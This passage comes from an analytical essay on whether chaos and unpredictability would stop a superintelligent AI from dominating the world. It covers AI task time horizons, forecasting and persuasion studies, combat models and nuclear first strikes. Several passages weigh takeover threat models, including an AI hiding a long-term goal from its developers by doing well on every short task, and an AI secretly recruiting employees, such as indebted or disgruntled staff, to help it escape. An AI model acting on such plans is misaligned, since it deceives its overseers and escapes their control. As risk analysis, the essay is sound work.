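An AI trained on short tasks also may not have long-term goals at all. Barak and Edelman describe an AI programmer that earns a reward for each piece of code that passes its tests. It could write one faulty test, losing a reward now but making its future tasks easier. They expect it wouldn't, because its training rewards each task separately.

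Critics have replied that companies may have a commercial reason to train AI on longer-term outcomes, such as profits, because doing so may get better results. They also worry that an AI might acquire a long-term goal by accident and then do well on every short task so that its developers don't change the goal. Its training results could look exactly like those of an AI with no such goal.

### From 27 hours to ten years

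Barak and Edelman also had a technical reason to expect AI to be better at short tasks. In reinforcement learning, an AI learns by trial and error from rewards. If the reward comes only when the task is finished, and each step might lead to a dead end, successes become exponentially rarer as the task gets longer. With a 1% risk at each step, about 37% of attempts at a 100-step task succeed. For a 1,000-step task, only about one attempt in 23,000 does, so the AI has very little to learn from.

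Checkpoints make this much easier. Suppose the AI divides the 1,000 steps into ten stages and repeats each stage until it passes a test. Each stage takes 2.7 attempts on average, so the ten stages take about 27 attempts in total. This works only if the tests are accurate and the AI can return to the last stage it passed. Programmers can usually arrange both, but a general who loses a battle can't go back and fight it again.

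Since 2022, AI has become far better at long tasks that a computer can check. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that the best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on mainly software tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

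The difficulty of training AI for long tasks has been much less of an obstacle than the 2022 essay suggested, at least in software. This is less of a problem for the main argument, which always included the prediction that AI would become an excellent engineer.

The trend is more certain than the 27-hour estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. But a consistent error in the estimates of human working time could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

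Tenfold increases in task length are not all equally hard for AI either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks.

Ordinary work is harder for AI than test tasks of the same length. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. That suggests a time horizon of only a few hours, although the success rate had doubled since March.

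The gap seems wider when the work has to be more reliable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. Estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that the research group Epoch AI also tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

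These gaps may close quickly. If the trend continued, the time horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 20,000 hours in nine and a half doublings, which would take just under three years. An AI with that horizon could complete software projects that would take one engineer ten years of full-time work.

An AI that can complete long tasks by METR's measure would not necessarily be able to carry out a ten-year strategy, because METR's hours measure the amount of work in a task, and a strategy can take ten years even if it involves much less work. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person might write a decade's worth of code in five weeks, but it would still have to wait four years between presidential elections. It would also face opponents who change their plans in the meantime, which it doesn't face when a test program checks its code.

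Long-term strategy is also much harder to practise than software tasks. If an AI needs 10,000 attempts to learn a software task, and each attempt takes a minute to test, 100 computers can test them all in under two hours. The AI can't try 10,000 ten-year strategies in the real world. It could practise in a simulation, but it would learn the wrong lessons if the simulated rivals behaved differently from the real ones.

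The models did worse on some other METR tasks, which called for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the view that AI learns more slowly where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. But a philosophical argument isn't a chaotic system, so better training might remove this weakness without making the long-term future any easier to predict.

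## What AI results in forecasting and persuasion show

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that computers far outplay people at chess but think few real-world tasks are like that. They expect many other tasks to have a high "irreducible error", which nobody can avoid because the events themselves are partly random, and they think people already perform close to the limit this sets. They have turned this idea into two testable predictions.

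"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple software. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest.

### Irreducible error and the Brier score

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

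Suppose that 70% is the best estimate anyone could make. A forecaster who says 70% will then score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. One who says 50% always scores 0.25. One who says 90% also averages 0.25, because the score punishes overconfidence heavily when the event fails to happen. If the best possible estimate is p and the forecaster says q, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

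Here p(1 − p) is the irreducible error, and (q − p)² is the forecaster's own mistake, which skill can reduce to zero.

The irreducible part depends on what a forecaster can find out. If a president has secretly decided not to run again, a 70% chance of running might still be the best estimate anyone could make from the newspapers, but someone who had read the president's messages could put it at 0%. The irreducible part might therefore be smaller for an AI that was good at hacking than for forecasters who use only public information.

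### AI against the best human forecasters

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won the latest round by an average of 0.26 points per question, a lead so small that it could easily be luck. They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

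The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A gap of 20 points would result, for example, if the professionals gave that outcome 60% and the bots gave it 49%. With a gap of 0.26 points, the bots would give it 59.8%. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

AI systems also took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup that ended in September 2026, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The contest is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before. While it was still running, de Neufville (2026) warned in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that such results are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests. He works with a company that makes one of the bots, so he had no obvious reason to play down their success.

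De Neufville thinks AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. In half an hour, it can do work that would take him a week. For one question, his company's bot read election results in Amharic from PDFs published by Ethiopia's election board, and for another it monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Finding more of the available facts is an advantage, but a different one from being able to predict chaotic systems further ahead.

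A third comparison, ForecastBench, measures AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records over many questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the best systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind. The comparison is indirect, because the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

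Some of the bots may also be accurate because they copy human forecasts. ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and it can show the bots the current market price. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* reports that the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Good Judgment has an interest here because it sells human forecasts, but the correlation matters because a bot that copies the market will level off at the market's accuracy even if much better forecasts are possible.

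Top human forecasters, in turn, already use AI to find information, according to de Neufville. It is becoming hard to say what a purely human forecast would look like.

### A ceiling or a crossing point

AI has caught up with the best human forecasters but has not clearly passed them. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, but the results would look much the same if AI had just reached the human level and were going to keep improving.

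Daniel Reeves, who writes a newsletter about AI, expects a limit on how well AI can forecast. In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), he compares most forecasting to predicting next month's weather. He and his colleagues had found in 2010 that prediction markets were only slightly better than very simple statistical models at forecasting sports results and film revenues. In his view, even a superhuman forecaster could add little to the rule that the better team usually wins. He limits this claim to the next couple of years and says it may not hold for a true superintelligence.

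The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (2026) that sports leagues try to keep matches close, for example by capping team salaries. The sports markets scored about 0.04 Brier points better than a forecaster who always said 50%, while Metaculus's professionals, whose questions are mostly geopolitical, scored 0.13 better. World politics therefore seems more predictable than sport, although these scores don't show how much forecasts of it could improve.

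Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top human forecasters. Based on earlier advances, such as the growing lead of chess programs over people, he roughly guesses that the best possible AI would on average have given between 54% and 62% to events that a market gave a 50% chance and that later happened. That advantage would be valuable to anyone who could use it many times, but a planner with such forecasts would still often be surprised.

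The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI progress, accepts that some forecasting error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit on accuracy should be at the human level. In 1980, the best forecasters anyone knew of were professional pundits. Superforecasters later did better, and teams of them with good software did better still. Since the best performance of the day twice turned out not to be the limit, there is good reason to doubt that people have reached it now, but this record can't show that there is much room left to improve.

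Scores alone won't settle the question. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, another of Alexander's posts, explains that even a perfect record is unimpressive on easy questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. We can rank forecasters against each other, but nobody knows the best possible score on a given set of questions.

If new models kept improving at mathematics and programming for several years while their forecasts did not improve, a ceiling on forecasting accuracy would become much more likely. The bots' change from −1.25 to −0.26 between spring and summer 2026 is too small, and covers too short a time, to show whether they are levelling off.

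Researchers could also average the forecasts of people and bots to test whether either group has reached the limit of accuracy. Suppose the best possible estimate is 70%, the people say 60% and the bots say 80%. Each group has an average Brier score of 0.22, so they appear to have reached the same limit. But the average of their forecasts is 70%, which gets a better score of 0.21. If averaging regularly helped like this, neither group could have been at the limit. If it didn't help, they might be at the limit or might just be making the same mistakes.

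De Neufville says the bots still can't open certain web pages and sometimes misapply the rules of probability. These faults look fixable, which suggests the bots can improve at least a little more.

Even if forecasting has a low ceiling, other abilities may not. Reeves expects AI to become wildly superhuman at most things and thinks forecasting is a poor test of AI's importance. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that takes no skill, so no player can be better than another. A ceiling on forecasting would support the sceptics' claims about strategy, but it would not stop an AI from designing better factories.

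### Forecasts years ahead

Most of these contests concern events only weeks or months away. One question in the spring round was how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. A plan for world domination would probably also depend on events several years ahead, and the best evidence on how well those can be predicted comes from human forecasters.

Tetlock, the psychologist whom Barak and Edelman cite, began studying experts in the 1980s. Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that Tetlock was struck that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock then collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. He and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance on forecasts about five years ahead.

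In a later tournament, superforecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead, so skill made a large difference, at least within a year. Nobody knows whether an AI could triple that range again. If it did, it would roughly match ordinary forecasters' 100-day accuracy at 900 days, which is still only two and a half years.

Some things are easier than others to forecast over long periods. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock et al., 2023) examined forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. One possible reason is that a nuclear programme takes years of engineering, while a border can move after the sudden collapse of a state or a short war.

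A well-known forecast about AI shows a similar split. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, now at the AI Futures Project, described year by year what he expected to happen up to 2026. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, judges that his technical predictions mostly held up, including the rise of chatbots and AI agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but that most of his political, geopolitical and cultural predictions did not. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, although they disagree with Kokotajlo about much else. One person's forecast is weak evidence, but these results are what one would expect if engineering is easier to predict than politics.

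Strategists also need to forecast how one event would change the chance of another, which these contests rarely test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, distinguishes asking whether the Democrats will win an election from asking how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Anyone choosing between two plans has to forecast the effects of each. These forecasts are hard to check, because the planner can carry out only one plan and never sees what the other would have done. Alexander says researchers still need to learn how far AI's success extends to such questions.

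### Persuasion in experiments

AI has a clearer lead over people in persuasion than in forecasting. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved opinion compared with an unrelated chat, and how much further AI moved it.

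| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, had eight hours of paid preparation and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. In coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. No human persuader beat the AI's average by more than chance would explain.

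The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones.

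This result is in tension with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people's slowness is irrelevant in most areas. When the AI was limited to human speed, it was no more persuasive than the best people, as they might have expected, but an AI outside the experiment doesn't have to write that slowly.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

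It may also be hard to get people into such conversations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

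Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation. The gap may be partly because people seldom raise economic policy with a chatbot, which gave the covert persuader few chances, but a real covert campaign would face the same limit. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of real-world AI persuasion that matches the experimental results, although successful secret persuasion would be hard to detect.

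### Acting against one's own interest

None of these results directly tests Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which is about getting people to act against their own interest. People can agree with a policy without giving anything up. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in survey experiments that AI moved political views more than standard campaign advertisements did, but it also did not test whether people would act against their own interest.

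Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment comes closer because it involved real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7. But Narayanan and Kapoor had rejected an earlier test in which people gave up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity voluntarily. A gift of at most £1 is even weaker evidence about whether an AI could talk someone into ruining themselves.

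False beliefs might also lead people to harm themselves. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that AI could substantially increase people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as reduce it. Someone who believed the wrong theory might well act against their own interest, but the experiment didn't test whether anyone would. Later corrections reversed the effect, so an AI spreading falsehoods might have to keep its targets away from anyone who could correct them.

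A proper test would have to ask people to risk something that mattered to them, such as their savings or their job, and compare AI with skilled human fraudsters. Researchers could hardly run such a test ethically.

The self-interest condition also doesn't cover much of what an AI would need from people. As Reeves points out, an AI can hire workers as any business does. A builder who accepts good wages to put up a data centre is acting in their own interest, even if the data centre later helps someone take over the world. The condition matters more when an AI needs someone to take a serious personal risk, such as an engineer who would go to prison for helping it escape.

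### Chaos in the brain and manipulation

Parts of the nervous system seem to be chaotic, which gives some support to Heninger and Johnson's suggestion that chaos in the brain might protect people from manipulation. AI Impacts describes an experiment on guinea pig neurons in which small differences doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds. In a human brain during an epileptic seizure, such differences double in less than half a second. Researchers disagree about whether the normal activity of the whole brain is chaotic.

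AI Impacts concludes that complete control of a brain would require constant, microscopic corrections that nobody could make. This seems right, but persuasion requires far less control. A fundraiser needs a donor to agree, but doesn't need to determine which neurons fire or even which words the donor uses.

One of AI Impacts' own examples shows how an ordinary signal can bring order to chaotic activity. The part of a rabbit's brain that handles smell normally fires chaotically. When the rabbit meets a smell it has learned, the firing settles into a regular pattern specific to that smell. The smell produces this pattern from outside, without anyone adjusting individual neurons.

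Conversation is also a form of closed-loop control, since a persuader can respond to each objection. A persuader who talks to many people can also rely on averages. Suppose a conversation raises the chance that someone will sign a petition from 10% to 15%. Nobody can predict which people will sign, but 10,000 independent conversations will produce between about 1,430 and 1,570 signatures 95% of the time. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI was significantly more persuasive than people in 45 of 49 groups, which included people of different ages and political views, so it didn't need a different method for each kind of person.

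Predicting how individuals will respond becomes more valuable when a refusal is dangerous. Suppose an AI secretly asks employees one at a time to help it escape. Each has a 5% chance of agreeing, and 10% of those who refuse report the request. The AI has about a 34% chance of finding a helper before someone reports it, however many employees there are. If it could pick out people twice as likely to agree, its chance would rise to about 53%.

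The AI could do this without modelling anyone's neurons, by looking for employees who were in debt or angry with their employer. Chaos in the brain would protect better if the plan depended on one person making one choice at a fixed moment, with no second attempt. Even then, it would help only if the choice was finely balanced, because a person who is firmly loyal or badly in need of money may decide the same way whatever their neurons are doing.

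## War

Anyone trying to dominate the world would have to defeat other countries' armed forces or frighten them into giving up. Long before chaos theory existed, soldiers were writing about how unpredictable war is.

### Friction and chance

In *On War*, unfinished at his death in 1831, the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz wrote that everything in war is simple, but the simplest thing is difficult. He blamed "friction", the countless small difficulties that distinguish real war from war on paper. In his examples, fog keeps a report from reaching the general, and rain makes a battalion late by turning a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. He added that even the least important man in a battalion can delay it.

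A war also has an opponent who fights back. Clausewitz compared the two sides to wrestlers, each trying to throw the other, so neither can decide alone how the match will go.

The historian Alan Beyerchen (1992), in *Clausewitz, Nonlinearity and the Unpredictability of War*, connects these ideas with modern mathematics. In a linear system, twice the cause produces twice the effect, and the effects of separate causes add up. Beyerchen argues that war breaks both rules and that Clausewitz knew it. For example, a beaten army abandons weapons and loses soldiers to desertion, which lowers morale and leads to further losses.

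Clausewitz wrote that a theory of war must balance passion, chance and political purpose, like an object hanging between three magnets. Beyerchen points out that a pendulum swinging over three magnets is a classic demonstration of chaos, because nobody can release it in exactly the same way twice and its path is different each time. He doesn't claim that Clausewitz anticipated chaos theory. His evidence is a close reading of Clausewitz's book, which doesn't show how fast small differences grow in a real war, and many nonlinear systems aren't chaotic.

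Beyerchen also uses the mathematician Henri Poincaré's account of chance, which helps show where intelligence would be useful. Some chance comes from many small causes, and averages make it manageable. A general can't know which trucks will break down but can estimate how many. Other chance comes from treating connected things as separate, as when a general plans a campaign without considering how it will affect an ally's next election. A better-informed planner should make that mistake less often.

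Tiny causes that grow, like the missing horseshoe nail that loses a war in the proverb, are the hardest to deal with. Beyerchen says nobody can work out beforehand which nail will matter. But an army can carry spare nails without knowing which one it will need.

An army of machines might suffer less friction. Clausewitz thought danger and physical exertion were among its greatest causes, and robots don't get frightened or tired. But an enemy can create friction on purpose. In Ukraine, both armies have learned to jam each other's drones, so both have had to keep redesigning their own.

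### A battle that extra soldiers can lose

The best-known evidence of chaos in combat comes from a computer model. Dewar, Gillogly and Juncosa (1991), in *Non-Monotonicity, Chaos and Combat Models*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, simulated a battle between a large Red army and a smaller but deadlier Blue one. The model has no randomness, so the same starting numbers always produce the same winner. Vinyard (2001), in *Reducing non-monotonicities in combat models*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, gives its rules:

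| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Losses per time step | 1 soldier for every 2,048 Red soldiers | 1 soldier for every 512 Blue soldiers |
| Calls for reinforcements if | Red has at least 4 times as many soldiers, or Blue is below 80% of its starting strength | Red has at most 2.5 times as many soldiers, or Red is below 80% of its starting strength |
| Withdraws and loses if | Red has at least 10 times as many soldiers, or Blue is below 70% of its starting strength | Red has at most 1.5 times as many soldiers, or Red is below 70% of its starting strength |

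Reinforcements come in groups of 300 and arrive 70 steps after the call. Each side can have up to five groups.

Extra soldiers often help. If Blue starts with 900 soldiers, Red loses until it has about 2,800 and wins with any larger number. But if Blue starts with 450, the winner switches back and forth many times as Red's starting strength rises from 700 to 1,800, or from about 1.6 to 4 times Blue's.

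More generally, the reversals fall between the two ratios at which the armies give up, 1.5 to 1 and 10 to 1. They are most common when Blue starts with fewer than about 500 soldiers and Red with fewer than about 1,800, perhaps because a group of 300 matters more to a small army.

Under these rules, a side can lose a battle because it has ten extra soldiers. Suppose Blue starts with 310 soldiers and Red with 770. Red has slightly less than 2.5 times as many, so it calls for reinforcements at once and gets 300 soldiers at step 70. Blue calls for reinforcements at step 144. It withdraws at step 209 after losing 30% of its soldiers, five steps before its reinforcements would have arrived.

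Now suppose that Red starts with 780 soldiers. That is slightly more than 2.5 times as many as Blue has, so Red doesn't call for reinforcements. Blue calls for them at step 174, and at step 244 they raise its strength from 225 to 525. Red is down to 653 by then, which is less than 1.5 times Blue's strength, so it withdraws and loses.

Dewar and colleagues concluded that reinforcement decisions based on the state of the battle can make a model chaotic, and that larger models could have the same problem. Vinyard later made 144 maps of the model's results, changing which two settings varied or the values of the others, and found similar reversals in 78 of them.

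### What happens when the model includes luck

Real battles involve luck, and adding randomness to the model might smooth out the reversals. Lucas (1997), in *A Study of Non-Monotonicity and Randomness in Combat Models*, found that the result can depend heavily on how much randomness a modeller adds and where.

Vinyard tested this by running each battle 1,000 times with small random changes and recording how often Red won. Randomizing casualty rates helped most, reducing his measure of the reversals by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 on average. Some other choices made the reversals about 100 times worse.

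In the best version, a larger army usually had a better chance of winning, so a general would again have good reason to want more soldiers. But the winner of any single battle was now uncertain over a wide range of starting strengths, including many at which one side had always won before.

Chaos in a model does not prove that war is chaotic. The reversals come partly from the simulated commanders' poor judgement. A Blue commander who knew that 300 soldiers were five steps away would presumably have stayed. Vinyard describes a 1994 article by an analyst named Cooper, who let the commanders count their reserves before deciding whether to withdraw and found that the reversals disappeared. Better decisions could therefore remove much of the sensitivity in this model, so chaos may offer less protection against a more intelligent enemy.

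Tagarev, Dolgov and colleagues (1994), in *Chaos in War*, looked for chaos in records of American aircraft losses in Vietnam, US Army casualties in western Europe during the Second World War, and American defence spending. They concluded that war is chaotic. But their tests work best on long, clean records, and one of their analyses of casualties used sets of only 196 data points. Some of these tests can also give a positive result for random data if each week tends to resemble the one before.

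### Large margins

If a side is strong enough, small accidents may not matter. In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for a battle in which every soldier can fire at any enemy. If armies of size A and B have equally good weapons, then

dA/dt = −cB and dB/dt = −cA

where c is the rate at which one soldier puts enemies out of action. Dividing one equation by the other gives A·dA = B·dB, so A² − B² stays the same throughout the battle. If A starts larger and both sides fight to the finish, the number of survivors is

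√(A² − B²)

Under Lanchester's square law, if 1,000 soldiers fight 990, the larger army wins with 141 survivors. If the smaller army had 20 more soldiers, it would win instead, with 142 survivors. But if 3,000 soldiers fight 1,000, the larger army wins with 2,828 survivors, and adding 20 soldiers to the smaller army reduces that only to 2,821.

In the close battle, the gap between the armies grows exponentially, from 10 soldiers to 141. The battle would be hard to predict, because a spy who miscounted one army by 2% could easily name the wrong winner. But it isn't chaotic, because nothing ever brings the gap back down.

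When weapons are unequal, each side's strength is proportional to how deadly each of its soldiers is, multiplied by the square of its numbers. An army outnumbered three to one therefore needs soldiers more than nine times as deadly to win. This could greatly benefit an actor with the industrial superiority described earlier, because doubling its robot army twice would increase its strength as much as making each robot 16 times as deadly.

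Lanchester's law is only a rough guide. When soldiers fire without being able to see their targets, a force's strength may be only proportional to its numbers, and 1,000 soldiers would then beat 990 with just ten survivors. The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, quotes the political scientist Stephen Biddle as saying that nobody has found empirical support for Lanchester's theory or for the old rule that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength.

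### Lopsided wars

Some real battles resemble the case of 3,000 against 1,000. At Omdurman in 1898, a British-led army of about 25,000 with machine guns and artillery faced roughly 50,000 Sudanese soldiers. Around 50 of the British-led force died, as did more than 10,000 Sudanese. It's hard to see how a small accident, such as a lost message or a lame horse, could have changed who won.

Better weapons weren't enough at Isandlwana in 1879, where about 20,000 Zulus, armed mostly with spears, destroyed a British-led force of about 1,800. By the square law, each defender would have had to be more than 120 times as effective as an attacker to match the Zulu force. The British commander had divided his army and left the camp unfortified, so the defeat was due more to poor judgement than to bad luck.

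In the Gulf War of 1991, the winner was much easier to predict than the number of American deaths. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in a 100-hour ground campaign. Some forecasts had put American deaths in the thousands, but only about 150 Americans died in combat.

Small accidents can matter more when the sides are evenly matched, as they roughly were in western Europe in 1940. That January, a German pilot lost his way in fog and came down in Belgium with a passenger carrying invasion plans. The Germans later adopted a different plan, an attack through the Ardennes forest, and France fell in six weeks. Hitler was already unhappy with the old plan, so historians disagree about how much the accident mattered.

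Stronger sides have also lost many wars. *How the Weak Win Wars* (Arreguín-Toft 2001) studied wars since 1800 in which one side was much stronger. The stronger side won about 70% of them, but fewer than half of those fought since 1950. Arreguín-Toft argues that weaker sides tend to win by refusing to fight in the way that suits their opponents, for example by using guerrilla tactics against an army trained for open battle.

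The United States won most of its large battles in Vietnam, but it withdrew its troops in 1973, and South Vietnam fell two years later. Clausewitz warned that the result of a war is never final, since a defeated state may see its defeat as temporary. A huge advantage in battle may therefore be only a small advantage in the war as a whole, especially if the winner then has to control a hostile population.

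Chaos explains little of the American defeat in Vietnam. For years, North Vietnam's leaders accepted far heavier losses than American voters were willing to accept. The United States also chose not to use nuclear weapons or invade the North. An AI that didn't care how many people died might fight very differently.

### Destroying every nuclear weapon

Clausewitz observed that real wars consist of several successive acts, so the losing side has time to bring up more of its strength. A surprise attack that destroyed a rival's whole nuclear arsenal would deny the rival that time. Pimpale says in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the attacker would have to destroy almost all the missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines. A state that could do this to every rival at once, without suffering unacceptable damage in return, would have a decisive strategic advantage.

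Suppose that the rival has 400 weapons and the attack destroys each with 99% probability, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is

0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

or about 2%. On average, four weapons survive, and each could destroy the centre of a city.

This is a reliability problem and has nothing to do with chaos. Missing one weapon doesn't make the attacker more likely to miss the next, and the attacker doesn't need to forecast anything far ahead. The arithmetic is the same as for a machine that works only if all 400 of its parts do. Two independent attempts at each weapon would raise the chance of destroying it to 99.99%, and the chance that none survives to 96%. With one attempt at each weapon, an attacker that could shoot down nine in ten of the surviving missiles would have a 67% chance that none got through.

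Real failures wouldn't be independent. A single submarine can carry 20 missiles, so missing one submarine could be disastrous. A cyberattack that disabled the enemy's command network might stop every launch or none.

The attacker also can't rehearse against the real target. A disarming attack has to work the first time, whereas a factory can produce faulty parts while its engineers improve the process. A superintelligence could run simulations and test its weapons separately, but it might still miss something that only the defenders know about, such as a hidden launcher or a submarine that left port early.

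### Whether AI could undermine deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's belief that the other could strike back. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* (Pimpale) lists three conditions for this: the victim's leaders must be able and willing to order retaliation, their weapons must survive, and the retaliation must do damage that the attacker cares about. An attacker has to defeat only one condition. It might kill the leaders, destroy the weapons, or protect itself with shelters and missile defences.

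*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how AI could help with the first two. AI could make it much easier to find missiles and submarines, and autonomous weapons could attack them and their command systems very quickly. Countries that feared such an attack might prepare to launch at the first ambiguous warning. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming first strike possible.

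In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, 80000_Hours (2026) interviewed two Carnegie Endowment for International Peace researchers who expect nuclear deterrence to survive, though they aren't certain. They agree that if it didn't, AI could let one state dominate its adversaries. They also warn that even if deterrence survives, AI could make nuclear war more likely by encouraging arms races and leaving leaders less time to decide.

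Submarines are a good reason to doubt that a disarming strike would work. Seawater blocks most light and radio waves, so searchers rely heavily on sound, and a quiet submarine can hide in a very large area. Better software can find fainter signals in the data, but the attacker still has to put enough sensors in the ocean, and the defender can interfere with them or send out decoys.

But the defender might be slow to adapt. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, a new American design, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. Even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. If the attacker's industry doubled every year, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten years.

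Some countermeasures are much faster. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) discusses systems that would retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed the leadership. The Soviet system Dead Hand could help to do this. Automatic retaliation might deter even a far more intelligent attacker, but a false alarm could start a war that nobody wanted. The Soviet Union also had a program, VRYAN, that estimated the risk of an American first strike. In 1983 the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher alert during a NATO exercise.

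A simple formula shows how much the chance of success matters. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a first strike becomes worthwhile when the prize is worth at least

V = (I + (1 − π)·D)/π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the attack. If I is small, the prize has to be worth 49 times the damage to justify the attack when π is 2%, but only 4% of the damage when π is 96%. Few leaders would decide this way, but the calculation shows why a modest improvement in each attack could be so dangerous. Raising the success rate against each weapon from 99% to 99.99% changes retaliation from almost certain to unlikely.

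The same paper argues that the race to build human-level AI is less stable than a nuclear standoff because the loser would have no way to retaliate. But it assumes that the winner will dominate completely, which is the point in dispute, since a nuclear power that fell behind in AI would still have its nuclear-armed submarines to retaliate with.

Rivals might also act before the leader could disarm them. Pimpale cites *Superintelligence Strategy*, which argues that countries would have a strong reason to sabotage or bomb a project that seemed about to give someone a decisive advantage. Data centres are large and hard to hide, so the leader might need to win a conflict before its AI was powerful enough to guarantee victory.

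### The American atomic monopoly

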